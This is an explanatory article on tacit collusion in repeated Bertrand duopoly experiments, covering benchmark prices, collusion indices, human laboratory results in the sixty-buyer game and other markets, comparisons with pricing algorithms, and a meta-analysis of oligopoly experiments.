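# How human duopolies price in repeated Bertrand experiments, and how pricing algorithms compare

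## The repeated pricing game and its benchmark prices

In the Bertrand model of competition, sellers choose prices and buyers decide what to buy at those prices. The model is named after Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who sketched the idea in 1883 in a review of a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model, sellers choose quantities, and the total quantity determines the price. A Bertrand duopoly is a Bertrand market with two sellers. In a repeated Bertrand duopoly, the same two sellers set prices round after round, and each can see what the other charged before.

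Economists use this game to study tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communication or agreement. Experimenters have paid people to play such games since the 1960s, and researchers have recently put pricing algorithms into the same markets. To decide whether a pair of sellers colluded, a researcher has to compare their prices with a competitive price, and more than one price could serve as that benchmark.

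### Undercutting in a single round

Suppose two sellers make identical goods at the same cost per unit, and either could serve every buyer. Buyers go to the cheaper seller. If both charge the same price above cost, they split the market equally, and either could double its sales by charging a cent less, with almost the same margin. The rival can do the same, so no shared price above cost is stable. Unequal prices don't last either, because at least one seller can earn more by changing its price. The undercutting stops only when price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The standard result for a single encounter is that identical firms with constant marginal cost and no fixed costs should price at marginal cost and make zero profit (Orland 2025).

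A pair of prices is a Nash equilibrium if neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. Both sellers pricing at cost is a weak equilibrium, because a seller who raises its price still earns zero profit. Economists call this zero-profit result the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors rarely seem enough to eliminate profit in real markets. Dufwenberg and Gneezy tested the prediction in the laboratory in *Price competition and market concentration* and found that it does poorly with two sellers.

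Much of the argument rests on the goods being identical. With differentiated products, two brands of coffee for instance, some buyers stay with the dearer seller, and a price cut wins only part of the rival's trade. At some price above cost, the extra customers no longer make up for the margin lost on the existing ones, and undercutting stops there. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, the best-known simulation of pricing algorithms, used a market of this sort with "logit" demand. Seller 1's sales are

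q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where p is a price, a₁ and a₂ are the qualities of the two products, a₀ is the appeal of buying neither, and μ measures how different the products are in buyers' eyes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt that market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, with a cost of 1, qualities of 2, a₀ of 0 and μ of 0.25. The Nash price is then about 1.473, well above cost, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.925. If both charge 1.925 and one of them drops to 1.473, by the formula that seller's share of potential buyers rises from 36% to 78%. The rival's share falls to 13%, whereas it would fall to zero if the goods were identical.

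### A market with sixty buyers

One version of the identical-goods game is small enough to solve by hand. Dufwenberg and Gneezy introduced this type of market in 2000, and two later studies of pricing algorithms used the version described here: *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025). Sixty computerised buyers each want one unit per round and will pay at most 4. Two sellers with zero costs simultaneously choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The market price is the lower of the two prices, which is what buyers pay.

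Whole-number prices weaken the undercutting argument because the smallest possible cut is a full unit. Two sellers who both charge p earn 30p each. If one cuts its price to p − 1, it serves all sixty buyers and earns 60(p − 1). The cut raises its earnings only if 60(p − 1) > 30p, or p > 2.

| Common price | Profit per seller | Profit from undercutting by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no lower price exists |
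| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 |

The Nash prices of the stage game, a single round of the repeated game, are 0, 1 and 2. If both sellers charge 3 or both charge 4, either one gains by undercutting. At 2, undercutting leaves a seller's profit unchanged, and at 1 it would mean giving the goods away. At 0, a seller who raised the price would sell nothing, because all the buyers would stay with the rival. No pair of unequal prices is an equilibrium. Joint profit is sixty times the market price up to 4, and buyers won't buy at 5, so the monopoly price is 4.

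With a third seller, a price of 2 would no longer be an equilibrium, since each seller would earn 40 there and could earn 60 by cutting to 1. Werner, who studied markets with two and three sellers, took 1 as the competitive price partly for this reason. A price of 0 is also an equilibrium with three sellers, but they all earn less than at 1. Werner still included 0 and 5 among the available prices. Without them, the competitive and monopoly prices would be the lowest and highest available, and a program that merely drifted to either extreme would seem to be competing or colluding.

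### When collusion at the monopoly price is stable

In a single round the price of 4 does not survive, because 180 beats 120. Repetition changes the sum, since the rival can respond in the next round. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a profit one round ahead relative to the same profit now. Suppose both sellers charge 4 for as long as both have always done so, and charge 0 for ever after any departure. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. A seller who keeps to it earns 120 + 120d + 120d² + …, which adds up to 120/(1 − d). The best departure is to charge 3, take 180 once, and earn nothing from then on. Staying at 4 is therefore at least as good when

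120/(1 − d) ≥ 180, that is, when d ≥ 1/3.

The same steps for a common price of 3 give 90/(1 − d) ≥ 120, or d ≥ 1/4. Sellers need less patience to sustain the lower price because undercutting it brings in less. A softer punishment raises the minimum d. Collusion at 4 requires d to be at least 0.4 if the sellers fall back for ever on a price of 1, where each still earns 30 a round, and at least 0.5 if they fall back on 2.

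Grim trigger has a practical drawback: a single slip ends the high prices for good. The algorithm that both Normann and colleagues and Werner used in their experiments is more forgiving. It follows a rule known as win-stay lose-shift. It charges 4 after a round in which both sellers charged 4, drops to 1 after a deviation, and goes back to 4 once both have charged 1. A deviator who follows the same rule afterwards pays for the undercut with one poor round. From the third round on, play is the same whether or not anyone deviated, so it is enough to compare the first two:

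120 + 120d ≥ 180 + 30d, that is, d ≥ 2/3.

The punishment is also credible, meaning that a seller has no reason to deviate from it. In the punishment round, a seller who charges more than 1 makes no sales, and one who charges 0 earns no revenue. Either deviation also delays the return to 4.

### Random stopping in place of an infinite horizon

These calculations assume that the game has no last round, but laboratory sessions end. If the sellers know which round is the last, nobody can punish what happens in it. In a game with a single Nash price, both will then charge that price in the last round, so threats made in the round before have no force, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Collusion is slightly easier to sustain in the sixty-buyer game because it has three Nash prices. Sellers could charge 2 in the last round if neither had undercut the other, and 0 if either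 had. The difference is worth 60 to each seller, which equals the gain from undercutting a price of 4.

Experimenters usually end the game at random so that players don't know in advance which round will be the last. After every round, a computer draw determines whether the supergame, one complete repeated game against the same rival, continues. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces the method to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. In both sixty-buyer studies, the continuation probability is 95%, and participants know it. The next round is therefore played with probability 0.95 and the one after it with probability 0.95², which are the weights a discount factor of 0.95 would give to profits in those rounds. Werner notes that this equivalence holds for a risk-neutral player, one who cares only about average earnings.

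With a 95% chance of continuing after each round, a supergame lasts 20 rounds on average, though any one may be much shorter or longer. Werner used a random number generator to set the lengths in advance, so that they were the same in every session. The supergames lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds.

A continuation probability of 0.95 exceeds every threshold derived above, but the loss from undercutting varies greatly with the punishment. Two sellers who stay at 4 can each expect to earn 2,400 over the supergame. A seller who undercuts a grim trigger rival can expect 180, while one who undercuts a win-stay lose-shift rival and then resumes cooperating can expect 180 + 28.5 + 2,166, or 2,374.5. Undercutting the win-stay lose-shift rival therefore reduces expected profit by 25.5, or about 1%. This loss is enough to make win-stay lose-shift an equilibrium, but a laboratory participant could easily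 fail to notice it.

People may also play differently when a game could stop after any round than when later profits count for less. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. They held the discount factor at 0.75 and varied how they implemented it. Ordinary random stopping produced the most cooperation. In a second version, the first four rounds were certain, with payoffs shrinking from one to the next, and random stopping began only after that. Cooperation was steadier within a game, but more participants defected throughout. A third version replaced the uncertain future with a one-off coordination game, and participants behaved much as people do when they know when the game will end. The stopping rule can therefore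 affect how people play, at least in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why theory alone does not predict the price

With a continuation probability of 95%, 3 and 4 are both stable prices. The stage-game Nash prices 0, 1 and 2 are stable at any level of patience, because repeating an equilibrium of the single round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. Sellers could also alternate between prices in many patterns. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any division of profits that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

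Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled prisoner's dilemma experiments from 15 papers, with more than 157,000 choices, to look for regularities in behavior. Cooperation was more common where it could be an equilibrium, but many people defected even then. It became frequent only where cooperating was still a good choice for someone quite unsure what the other player would do.

The same kind of sum is possible for the sixty-buyer game. Suppose a seller believes that the rival will follow one of two plans. A patient rival starts at 4 and retreats to 1 for good after any deviation, while an impatient one charges 3 in the first round and 1 from then on. The seller's own choice is between the same two plans. Their expected profits at a 95% continuation probability are these:

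| Seller's plan | Against a patient rival | Against an impatient rival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2,400 | 570 |
| Impatient | 750 | 660 |

A patient seller risks 90 for a possible gain of 1,650, so patience is worthwhile once the seller believes there is a little over a 5% chance that the rival is patient too. By this standard the game is very favourable to collusion, and a pair that fails to collude forgoes a good deal of money.

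This standard leaves out how sellers coordinate on a price, however. Calvano and colleagues observe that the prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, whereas sellers face many prices above the competitive level and may find it hard to settle on one without talking. Even in the sixty-buyer game, a pair has to settle on 4 instead of 3 and reach some shared view of how long a punishment lasts. Theory identifies the prices that patient sellers could sustain, but experiments are needed to find out which of them sellers reach.

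### Four benchmark prices

Since the repeated game has no single prediction, experimenters take their benchmarks from the single round, even when participants play many. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, a review of several decades of oligopoly experiments, describes this as standard practice. The benchmarks in common use are:

- The Walrasian price is the price at which supply meets demand under perfect competition. It equals marginal cost when that cost is constant.
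- The Nash price is the one from which neither seller gains by moving alone in a single round.
- The monopoly price maximises the two sellers' joint profit.
- The relative-profit-maximising price is the one that sellers settle on if each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

Participants in an experiment may aim for the relative-profit benchmark because they treat the market as a contest, even though a seller who wants money should not care about the rival's earnings. Firms that copy whichever competitor earns most can end up at the same price. Huck et al. (2000), in *Does Information about Competitors' Actions Increase or Decrease Competition*, build on a theorem by Fernando Vega-Redondo that the only stable long-run outcome of such imitation is a price equal to marginal cost. *Framing in the games of competition* also includes the relative-profit point in its experimental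 design, alongside the Nash and joint-profit points.

In the textbook market, with identical goods, equal and constant costs, and prices that can vary by any amount, the Walrasian, Nash and relative-profit prices all equal marginal cost, and only the monopoly price is higher. When prices must be whole numbers, the first three can differ slightly. In the sixty-buyer game, the Walrasian price is 0 and the Nash prices are 0, 1 and 2. A seller who wants to earn more than its rival would cut from a common price of 2 to 1, which creates a lead of 60 without changing its own profit. From a common price of 1, no price change produces a lead, so the relative-profit prices are 0 and 1.

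The benchmark prices are much further apart when products are differentiated. For example, if two sellers have zero costs and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus the rival's price, a seller's profit is p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂). This is greatest when 12 − 4p₁ + p₂ = 0, and when both sellers satisfy this condition, they each charge 4. A seller who maximises the difference between its own profit and the rival's charges 3. Joint profit is greatest when both charge 6.

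| Benchmark | Sixty-buyer game | Differentiated example |
|---|---|---|
| Walrasian | 0 | 0 |
| Relative-profit-maximising | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Nash | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Monopoly | 4 | 6 |

A common price of 3.5 in the differentiated market is thus far above cost but below the Nash price. Measuring it from cost would suggest considerable collusion, while measuring it from Nash would suggest unusually fierce competition.

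### The collusion index

Prices from different experiments come in different units, so researchers convert them to a common scale. The collusion index expresses an observed price as a percentage of the distance from a competitive benchmark to the monopoly price:

index = 100 × (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

Engel explains the calculation with a quantity-setting (Cournot) market of three sellers from a 1963 study by Fouraker and Siegel. The Walrasian quantity was 60, the Nash quantity 45 and the joint-profit quantity 30. The groups produced 48.1 on average. Because a larger quantity means stronger competition in such markets, the index measures how far output falls below the Walrasian quantity, as a share of the gap between the Walrasian and joint-profit quantities. This gives (60 − 48.1)/(60 − 30), or about 40%. Measured from the Nash quantity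 instead, the index is about minus 21%. The same output therefore counts as fairly collusive by the first measure but more competitive than Nash by the second.

Values on the scale can fall below 0 or exceed 100, because sellers sometimes price below the competitive benchmark or above the monopoly price. Pricing above the monopoly price hurts buyers without benefiting the sellers. The experiments that Engel collected range from −96% to 136%.

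Engel had used the Nash price as the benchmark in an earlier review but switched to the Walrasian price in 2015 because the readers were antitrust authorities. Where the two benchmarks differ, sellers at the Nash price still take some of what consumers would keep under perfect competition, and some worthwhile trades never happen. A measure that starts from the Nash price would count that harm as zero. The Nash price is the better starting point for measuring how far sellers have gone beyond what each would do alone. Some authors report more than one index. Horstmann and colleagues used two in 2018, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*.

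In the sixty-buyer game the choice matters even among the Nash prices, as these values show.

| Average market price | Index from 0 | Index from 1 | Index from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | −50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 2.8 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 3.4 | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A market price of 2.8 is 70%, 60% or 40% collusive, depending on whether the competitive price is 0, 1 or 2. These percentages differ most at low prices and are equal at a price of 4. The choice of competitive price matters little within one experiment, because a higher price gets a higher index on any of the three scales. But it can reverse the ranking of results from different experiments. For example, an index of 60% measured from 0 corresponds to a market price of 2.4, while an index of 50% measured from 2 corresponds to a higher price of 3.

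There are arguments for each of the three prices. A price of 0 equals cost and is what buyers would pay under perfect competition. Werner's choice of 1 works for both two and three sellers. The argument for 2 is that sellers can sustain it without threats, so only higher prices need explaining. Normann and colleagues in effect set the limit at 2 when they class 0, 1 and 2 as competitive prices and treat 3 and 4 as possible signs of tacit collusion.

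Different distributions of prices can also produce the same average. An average of 2.8 could mean that six in ten pairs charge 4 and the rest charge 1, or that every pair charges 3 in four out of five rounds and 2 in the other.

Studies of algorithms often measure profit instead of price. Calvano and colleagues define the average profit gain as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at the Nash price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. They chose it because it allows direct comparison between markets with different demand and costs. In the sixty-buyer game it agrees with the price index. The two sellers together earn sixty times the market price, whether they tie or one of them serves everybody, so the average profit per seller is thirty times the market price. The profit gain is then (30p − 30p_N)/(120 − 30p_N), and dividing through by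 30 leaves (p − p_N)/(4 − p_N), which is the price index as a fraction. The agreement breaks down only if both sellers charge 5 and sell nothing.

With differentiated products, the price index and the profit gain differ because profit changes little near its peak. In the linear example above, a price of 5 is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, so the price index is 50%. Each seller earns 35 at that price, compared with 32 at the Nash price and 36 at the monopoly price, so the profit gain is 75%.

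Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average price index of 67% for their algorithms, which corresponds to a common price of about 1.775. At that price, the logit formula gives a profit gain of about 87%, close to the 85% they cite for the original simulations by Calvano and colleagues. The 67% price index and the 85% profit gain therefore describe nearly the same prices, though comparing them directly could suggest that the replication found much weaker collusion. Any comparison of either figure with a human result from the sixty-buyer game needs to state the benchmark and the quantity measured.

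### High prices and collusive strategies

All these indices measure an outcome, but collusion in the economist's sense is a kind of strategy. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. Such strategies produce high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. In Harrington's example, a group of firms lobbies the government for a price floor and ends up with high prices, though no firm has to fear retaliation from another.

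Two sellers in the sixty-buyer game who always charge 4, whatever the other does, have an index of 100% in every round. Yet either could switch to 3 and earn 180 a round for as long as the game lasts, because the other would never respond. Two sellers who both follow win-stay lose-shift have the same prices, index and profits as long as neither deviates, but neither would gain by undercutting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a 2026 paper on how fast algorithms reach high prices, likewise notes that unconditional high pricing cannot be an equilibrium, since a rival could exploit it by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues warn that algorithms may charge high prices simply because they failed to learn the competitive ones.

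Conversely, a pair that charges 1 in a punishment round scores 0% on Werner's benchmark, even though the low price helps keep their usual price high.

To tell the cases apart, researchers force one seller to deviate and watch what follows. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. After a forced one-round undercut, the rival usually cut its price, and then both prices climbed back. The undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. This is consistent with punishment, but a forced price increase set off the same drop and recovery. The researchers also computed the best possible reply to each program's fixed rule, and it earned 17.5% more than the program's own play, on average. The retaliation therefore made one particular deviation unprofitable but didn't deter better ones, which the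 programs had never tried. Prices stayed high without the full deterrence that Harrington's definition implies. Buyers paid the same either way, but the distinction affects how long such prices would last against a rival better at finding profitable deviations.

Collusion is explicit when sellers communicate or agree, and tacit when they reach an understanding by watching each other's prices. The strategies and prices may be identical in both cases. In a laboratory market without a communication channel, any collusion is tacit, and no antitrust authority punishes it.

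Outside the laboratory, the difference decides whether firms have broken the law. Harrington explains that the main American statute, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, reaches firms that agree to limit competition, and that courts have almost always wanted evidence of an overt act of communication. Tacit collusion is generally lawful in the United States and Europe. Calvano and colleagues attribute this tolerance to a belief that firms can hardly ever collude tacitly and to the difficulty of detecting it if they do. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a regulator might still want rules against the harm to consumers. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that the assumptions behind the tolerance do not hold for algorithms, so existing antitrust law already covers their tacit collusion. Experiments with laboratory duopolies can test the belief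 that tacit collusion is rare among human sellers.

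## Prices that human duopolies set in the laboratory

In the sixty-buyer game, two people with some experience typically reach a market price of about 3, one unit below the monopoly price of 4. When players face their first rival, the price averages between 2 and about 2.5. Tacit collusion between two human sellers is therefore common in this game, but usually incomplete. Duopolies with other rules also end up between the competitive and monopoly prices, though at different points.

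### Two experiments with the sixty-buyer game

Werner recruited 60 people for duopolies without algorithms and ran the sessions online in May and June 2021. Participants joined a web conference where they could ask the experimenter questions but could not talk to each other. Everyone played three supergames, each against a different person. Werner split them into ten groups of six and paired people only within their group. Behaviour could spread within a group but not between groups, so the experiment has ten independent observations.

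After every round, the sellers saw both prices and their own profit. In the instructions for a companion treatment, Werner compares the 95% continuation rule to rolling a twenty-sided die on which only a 20 ends the game. Each person received the profit from one randomly chosen supergame, at 130 experimental units to the euro, plus €4 for taking part. Across all treatments, participants earned an average of €11.30 for about half an hour. A single undercut from 4 to 3 earned an extra 60 units, or 46 cents, if the computer picked that supergame for payment.

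The mean market price was 2.14 in the first supergame, 2.75 in the second and 2.84 in the third. The mean across all rounds was 2.48, below the simple average of the three because the first supergame was the longest. Each seller earned about 1,313 units per supergame, according to the summary that Normann and colleagues later showed their own participants. Two sellers who charged 4 in every round would have earned 2,120 each.

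Normann and colleagues used the same market in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. In their baseline treatment, 100 people set all the prices themselves over five supergames. The computer drew new pairs at random within groups of ten, so two people could meet again later, which Werner's matching ruled out. Much as in Werner's experiment, participants learned prices and profits after each round and were paid for one supergame, at 140 units to the euro. Average earnings across the whole experiment were higher, at €18.61, including €6 for showing up.

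The mean market price in the baseline was 2.52 in the first supergame and 3.12 in the fifth. The table shows the collusion index for both experiments, calculated once with 1 as the competitive price and once with 2, the highest Nash price.

| Experiment and supergame | Mean market price | Index from 1 | Index from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner, first | 2.14 | 38% | 7% |
| Werner, second | 2.75 | 58% | 37% |
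| Werner, third | 2.84 | 61% | 42% |
| Normann and colleagues, first | 2.52 | 51% | 26% |
| Normann and colleagues, fifth | 3.12 | 71% | 56% |

The choice of benchmark matters most when participants are inexperienced. Werner's participants set an average price of 2.14 against their first rival, well above the benchmark of 1 but only slightly above the benchmark of 2. By the last supergame, prices were clearly collusive by either benchmark.

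### Practice and experience

The second experiment is harder to use as a purely human benchmark because everyone played three unpaid practice supergames, 15 rounds in all, against the collusive win-stay lose-shift algorithm before the first paid supergame. Normann and colleagues wanted all treatments to offer the same learning experience. They didn't tell the baseline group that it was practicing against an algorithm, because no algorithm was available in that treatment and the explanation might have caused confusion.

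Practicing against such an opponent teaches participants why high prices are profitable, and it may have raised the prices they later set against each other. Normann and colleagues point out that their baseline prices resemble those in earlier experiments with similar markets, which is evidence against a large effect. But all the baseline participants had this practice, so the experiment has no untrained group to compare them with.

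Werner's first supergame was also shorter, at 25 rounds. The number of observations in the regressions of Normann and colleagues implies that their first supergame lasted 56 rounds, the next three 25 in total, and the fifth 21. Their participants had thus played more rounds by the end of the first supergame than Werner's had before the last one began. The gap between 2.14 and 2.52 could come from the practice, the extra rounds, the laboratory setting or chance, and the two experiments cannot separate these explanations.

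The pattern of learning is nevertheless similar in both experiments, with most of the price increase coming soon after people left their first rival. In Werner's duopolies, the mean price rose by 0.61 between the first and second supergames and by only 0.09 between the second and third. In the other experiment, the reported averages imply a mean price of about 3.04 across the second, third and fourth supergames, which is roughly half a unit above the first supergame and less than a tenth of a unit below the fifth.

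### Opening prices and the course of a supergame

The increase was already visible in the first round. In the baseline of Normann and colleagues, the mean first-round market price rose from 2.38 in the first supergame to 3.08 in the fifth. Rivals who have not met before cannot yet be rewarding or punishing each other, so the higher opening price must come from what people learned in earlier games, such as a better grasp of the payoffs or more confidence that a stranger would also start high. Normann and colleagues note that opening moves often predict whether cooperation succeeds later.

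Within a supergame, average prices neither fell towards the competitive price nor rose much. Normann and colleagues found that the first-round price in a market was on average 0.11 lower than the price in later rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the 56 rounds of the first supergame, the mean price was only 0.14 above the opening price. Pairs that started low apparently had trouble raising their price, but a new rival gave both sellers a chance to start higher.

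The share of pairs in which both sellers charged the monopoly price of 4 rose over the first three rounds, most clearly in the fifth supergame. The mean market price hardly changed between the first and second rounds, so prices in some of the other pairs must have fallen. During the early rounds, some pairs probably settled on the monopoly price while others gave up on it.

### How often pairs collude fully

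The mean prices limit how often sellers can have charged the monopoly price of 4. If the market price never falls below 1 and no pair mistakenly charges 5, the share of rounds at 4 is greatest when all other rounds are at 1, and it then equals the index measured from 1. At most 61% of rounds in Werner's last supergame can therefore have been fully collusive, and at most 71% in the fifth supergame of Normann and colleagues.

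The index measured from 2 is a lower bound on the share of rounds with a market price of 3 or 4, because the mean could not be that far above 2 if fewer prices were above 2. This share was at least 42% in the last supergame of Werner's experiment and at least 56% in the fifth supergame of the other experiment. Experienced pairs therefore priced above the highest Nash price of the single-round game in a large share of rounds, but below the monopoly price in a good share of them.

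In one experiment, the mean price of 3.12 is possible only if at least 12% of rounds were at exactly 4. In the other, the mean of 2.84 requires no rounds at 4, since pairs could reach it by charging 3 most of the time. The distribution of prices matters to buyers because a price near 3 in every market moderately overcharges all of them, whereas a mix of 4 and 1 concentrates the harm on some.

Prices varied considerably between pairs. The fifth-supergame mean of 3.12 has a standard error of 0.11 across ten groups, so the group averages had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Each group average covers five pairs, which smooths out differences between them. If the pairs in a group had behaved independently, the standard deviation between individual pairs would have been close to 0.8, or about a quarter of the distance from 1 to 4. It would have been smaller if people in the same group had come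 to behave alike. A rough 95% range for the fifth-supergame mean is 2.9 to 3.3.

### A hundred prices instead of four

Two strangers can fairly easily choose the same price when the options are whole numbers between 0 and 4. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let sellers choose any whole-number price from 0 to 100. The sellers had no costs, and 300 computerised buyers would each pay up to 100 for one unit. The competitive price was therefore 0 or 1, and the monopoly price was 100.

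The finer scale also makes undercutting more tempting. In the sixty-buyer game, undercutting a common price of 4 raises that round's profit by half. In the market with a hundred prices, a seller who cuts the price from 100 to 99 almost doubles that round's profit, from 15,000 to 29,700.

Six pairs of students at the University of Exeter played this game without being able to communicate. Each pair stayed together for the whole game, which had 20 guaranteed rounds and then a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round, and lasted 29 rounds. Participants saw all prices after each round and were paid based on their total profits, not on one randomly chosen part. Fonseca and Normann excluded the first five rounds, when prices were still changing quickly, and found a mean market price of 50.4. The collusion index is therefore about 50%.

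The market price never reached 100. It was 99 in three of the 144 rounds (2.1%) and between 2 and 98 in all the others. The average posted price was 54.2, so the higher-priced seller, who sold nothing, typically asked about 8 more than the other. Sellers kept the market price far above cost, but Fonseca and Normann conclude that firms without communication "virtually never coordinated successfully".

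The pairs otherwise differed widely, and the standard deviation of their six averages was 21.2 percentage points. With so few pairs, the mean is also uncertain, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 28% to 73%. The 50% figure is good evidence that two people can keep prices well above the competitive level, but weak evidence of how far above.

### Sellers with falling average costs

Orland (2025) changed the costs in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*. A seller that served any buyers paid a fixed cost of 25 plus 1 for each unit, so the average cost of a unit fell as sales rose. A seller with no sales paid nothing. Buyers wanted 17 − p units, where p was the lower price, and sellers could choose any price from 0 to 9 in steps of 0.25. A seller serving the whole market earned (p − 1)(17 − p) − 25, which is about zero at a price of 2.75 and highest at 9.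 The Nash equilibrium price for a single round is about 3.

Fifty pairs of sellers played for 40 rounds and knew that number from the start. Most or all of the participants were students from Potsdam and nearby universities. They used tables showing the profit in euros from every combination of prices. When both sellers charged the same price, they split the buyers equally in half of the pairs, while in the other half a random draw gave one seller the whole market. The mean market price was 5.34 with the equal split, for an index of about 39% measured from 3, and 4.89 with the random draw, for an index of about 32%.

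Coordination on high prices was rare. On average, both sellers charged 8.75 or both charged 9 in 0.64 out of 40 rounds with the equal split, and in 2 out of 40 with the random draw. The median was zero in both cases, so at least half of the pairs never did this. Costs help explain why in the equal-split market. Two sellers who both charged 9 each paid the fixed cost and were left with 18 cents apiece. A seller who cut to 8.75 while the other stayed at 9 earned about a euro.

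Sellers would have earned more by taking turns. If one charged 9 and the other 8.75, and they swapped prices each round, each would have averaged about 50 cents. Pairs alternated this way for 3.4 rounds on average with the equal split and 1.9 with the random draw, and the median was again zero. Many posted prices were nevertheless at the very top of the scale. Orland interprets these as attempts to collude, in which one seller sets a very high price so that the other can go just below it. The rival may not have understood the offer, or may not have reciprocated.

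The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 or 1.5 between pairs, roughly a quarter of the distance from 3 to 9. As a share of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, this is close to the spread in Exeter. Prices followed a different path from those in the sixty-buyer baseline, rising at first and falling towards the end, which is plausible when both sellers know in advance which round is the last.

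Profits in this market can be fairly high even when the price index is low. A seller serving all the buyers earns 8 cents at a price of 3, about 66 cents at 5.34 and a euro at 9. A price of 5.34 is 39% of the way from 3 to the monopoly price of 9, but the profit is 63% of the way to the monopoly profit, so sellers had less to gain from raising the price the last few steps.

### The range of prices

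Prices can't be compared directly across these markets. A market price of 3 is close to full collusion in the sixty-buyer game, almost perfect competition in the market with a hundred prices, and the Nash price in Orland's market. The collusion index corrects for the difference in units but not for differences in incentives. The three markets differ in how much sellers gain by undercutting, how many prices they can choose from, what they know about when the game ends, and whether they play again with a new rival.

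Participants in Exeter and in Orland's experiment met only one rival, so the fairest comparison for their prices is with the first supergame of the sixty-buyer experiments.

| Pairs facing their first rival | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Mean market price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner | 1 | 4 | 2.14 | 38% |
| Normann and colleagues | 1 | 4 | 2.52 | 51% |
| Fonseca and Normann | 0 | 100 | 50.4 | 50% |
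| Orland, equal split | 3 | 9 | 5.34 | 39% |
| Orland, random draw | 3 | 9 | 4.89 | 32% |

On this comparison, the designs look more alike than they do in raw prices. People facing their first rival set prices about a third to a half of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This similarity depends partly on the benchmarks, because measuring the sixty-buyer game from a price of 2 would lower its two figures to 7% and 26%.

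Only the sixty-buyer game provides evidence on people who have already played against other rivals. There the index was 58% to 61% in Werner's later supergames and 71% in the last supergame of Normann and colleagues. Measured from a price of 2, the index was 42% in Werner's final supergame and 56% in that of Normann and colleagues. These experiments don't show whether a series of new rivals would raise prices as much in a market with a hundred prices, where there is no obvious price to stop at below 100 and a small undercut takes the whole market.

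The participants were mostly young people from university subject pools in Germany and England, playing for modest sums. For similar participants, it is reasonable to expect an index of 30% to 50% with a first rival, and 60% to 70% after some practice in the simplest market, where the competitive price is 1. A single pair could easily fall outside either range, because pairs within the same experiment differed by more than most of the experiments' averages did.

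## Pooled results from many oligopoly experiments

A single experiment usually changes only one or two features of a market, so it can't show which features matter most. A meta-analysis can compare these features by pooling the results of many experiments. Engel assembled 657 treatments (versions of an experimental market) from 140 publications and working papers. The data cover markets with 2 to 25 sellers, in price-setting (Bertrand) and quantity-setting (Cournot) games.

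### How Engel combined the experiments

Each treatment contributes its average collusion index over all rounds, measured from the Walrasian price or quantity. Engel weights each treatment by its number of independent observations. Ten fixed pairs count as ten observations, while a session in which everybody keeps changing rivals may count as one. Engel would have preferred to weight each result by its precision, but many papers don't report standard errors or don't explain how they calculated them.

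The average index is 49%. Measured from the Nash benchmark instead, the mean is −14% and the median 3%, so nearly half of the evidence comes from markets that were no more collusive than theory predicts for a single round. Engel takes this as a sign that publication bias is small, since the results are not concentrated on the collusive side. This is only partly reassuring, because journals may prefer papers that find a difference between two treatments, which could exaggerate the differences without moving the overall average.

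Treatments from the same paper share a laboratory, a pool of participants and many design details. Clustering the standard errors by paper accounts for this, which leaves the estimates unchanged but widens the margin of error. Engel reports results with and without clustering because Engel thinks it also discards the best evidence, which comes from experimenters who changed one feature and held the rest constant. The table shows the main estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from Engel's standard errors.

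| Feature | Change in index, in points | Interval without clustering | Interval with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers instead of two | −12.2 | −18.6 to −5.9 | −27.9 to 3.5 |
| Four sellers instead of two | −25.9 | −32.7 to −19.2 | −42.2 to −9.7 |
| Differentiated instead of identical products | 19.0 | 12.9 to 25.2 | 5.1 to 32.9 |
| Constant instead of rising unit costs | 17.4 | 10.9 to 23.9 | 1.6 to 33.2 |
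| Asymmetric instead of symmetric sellers | −1.5 | −7.6 to 4.5 | −16.3 to 13.2 |
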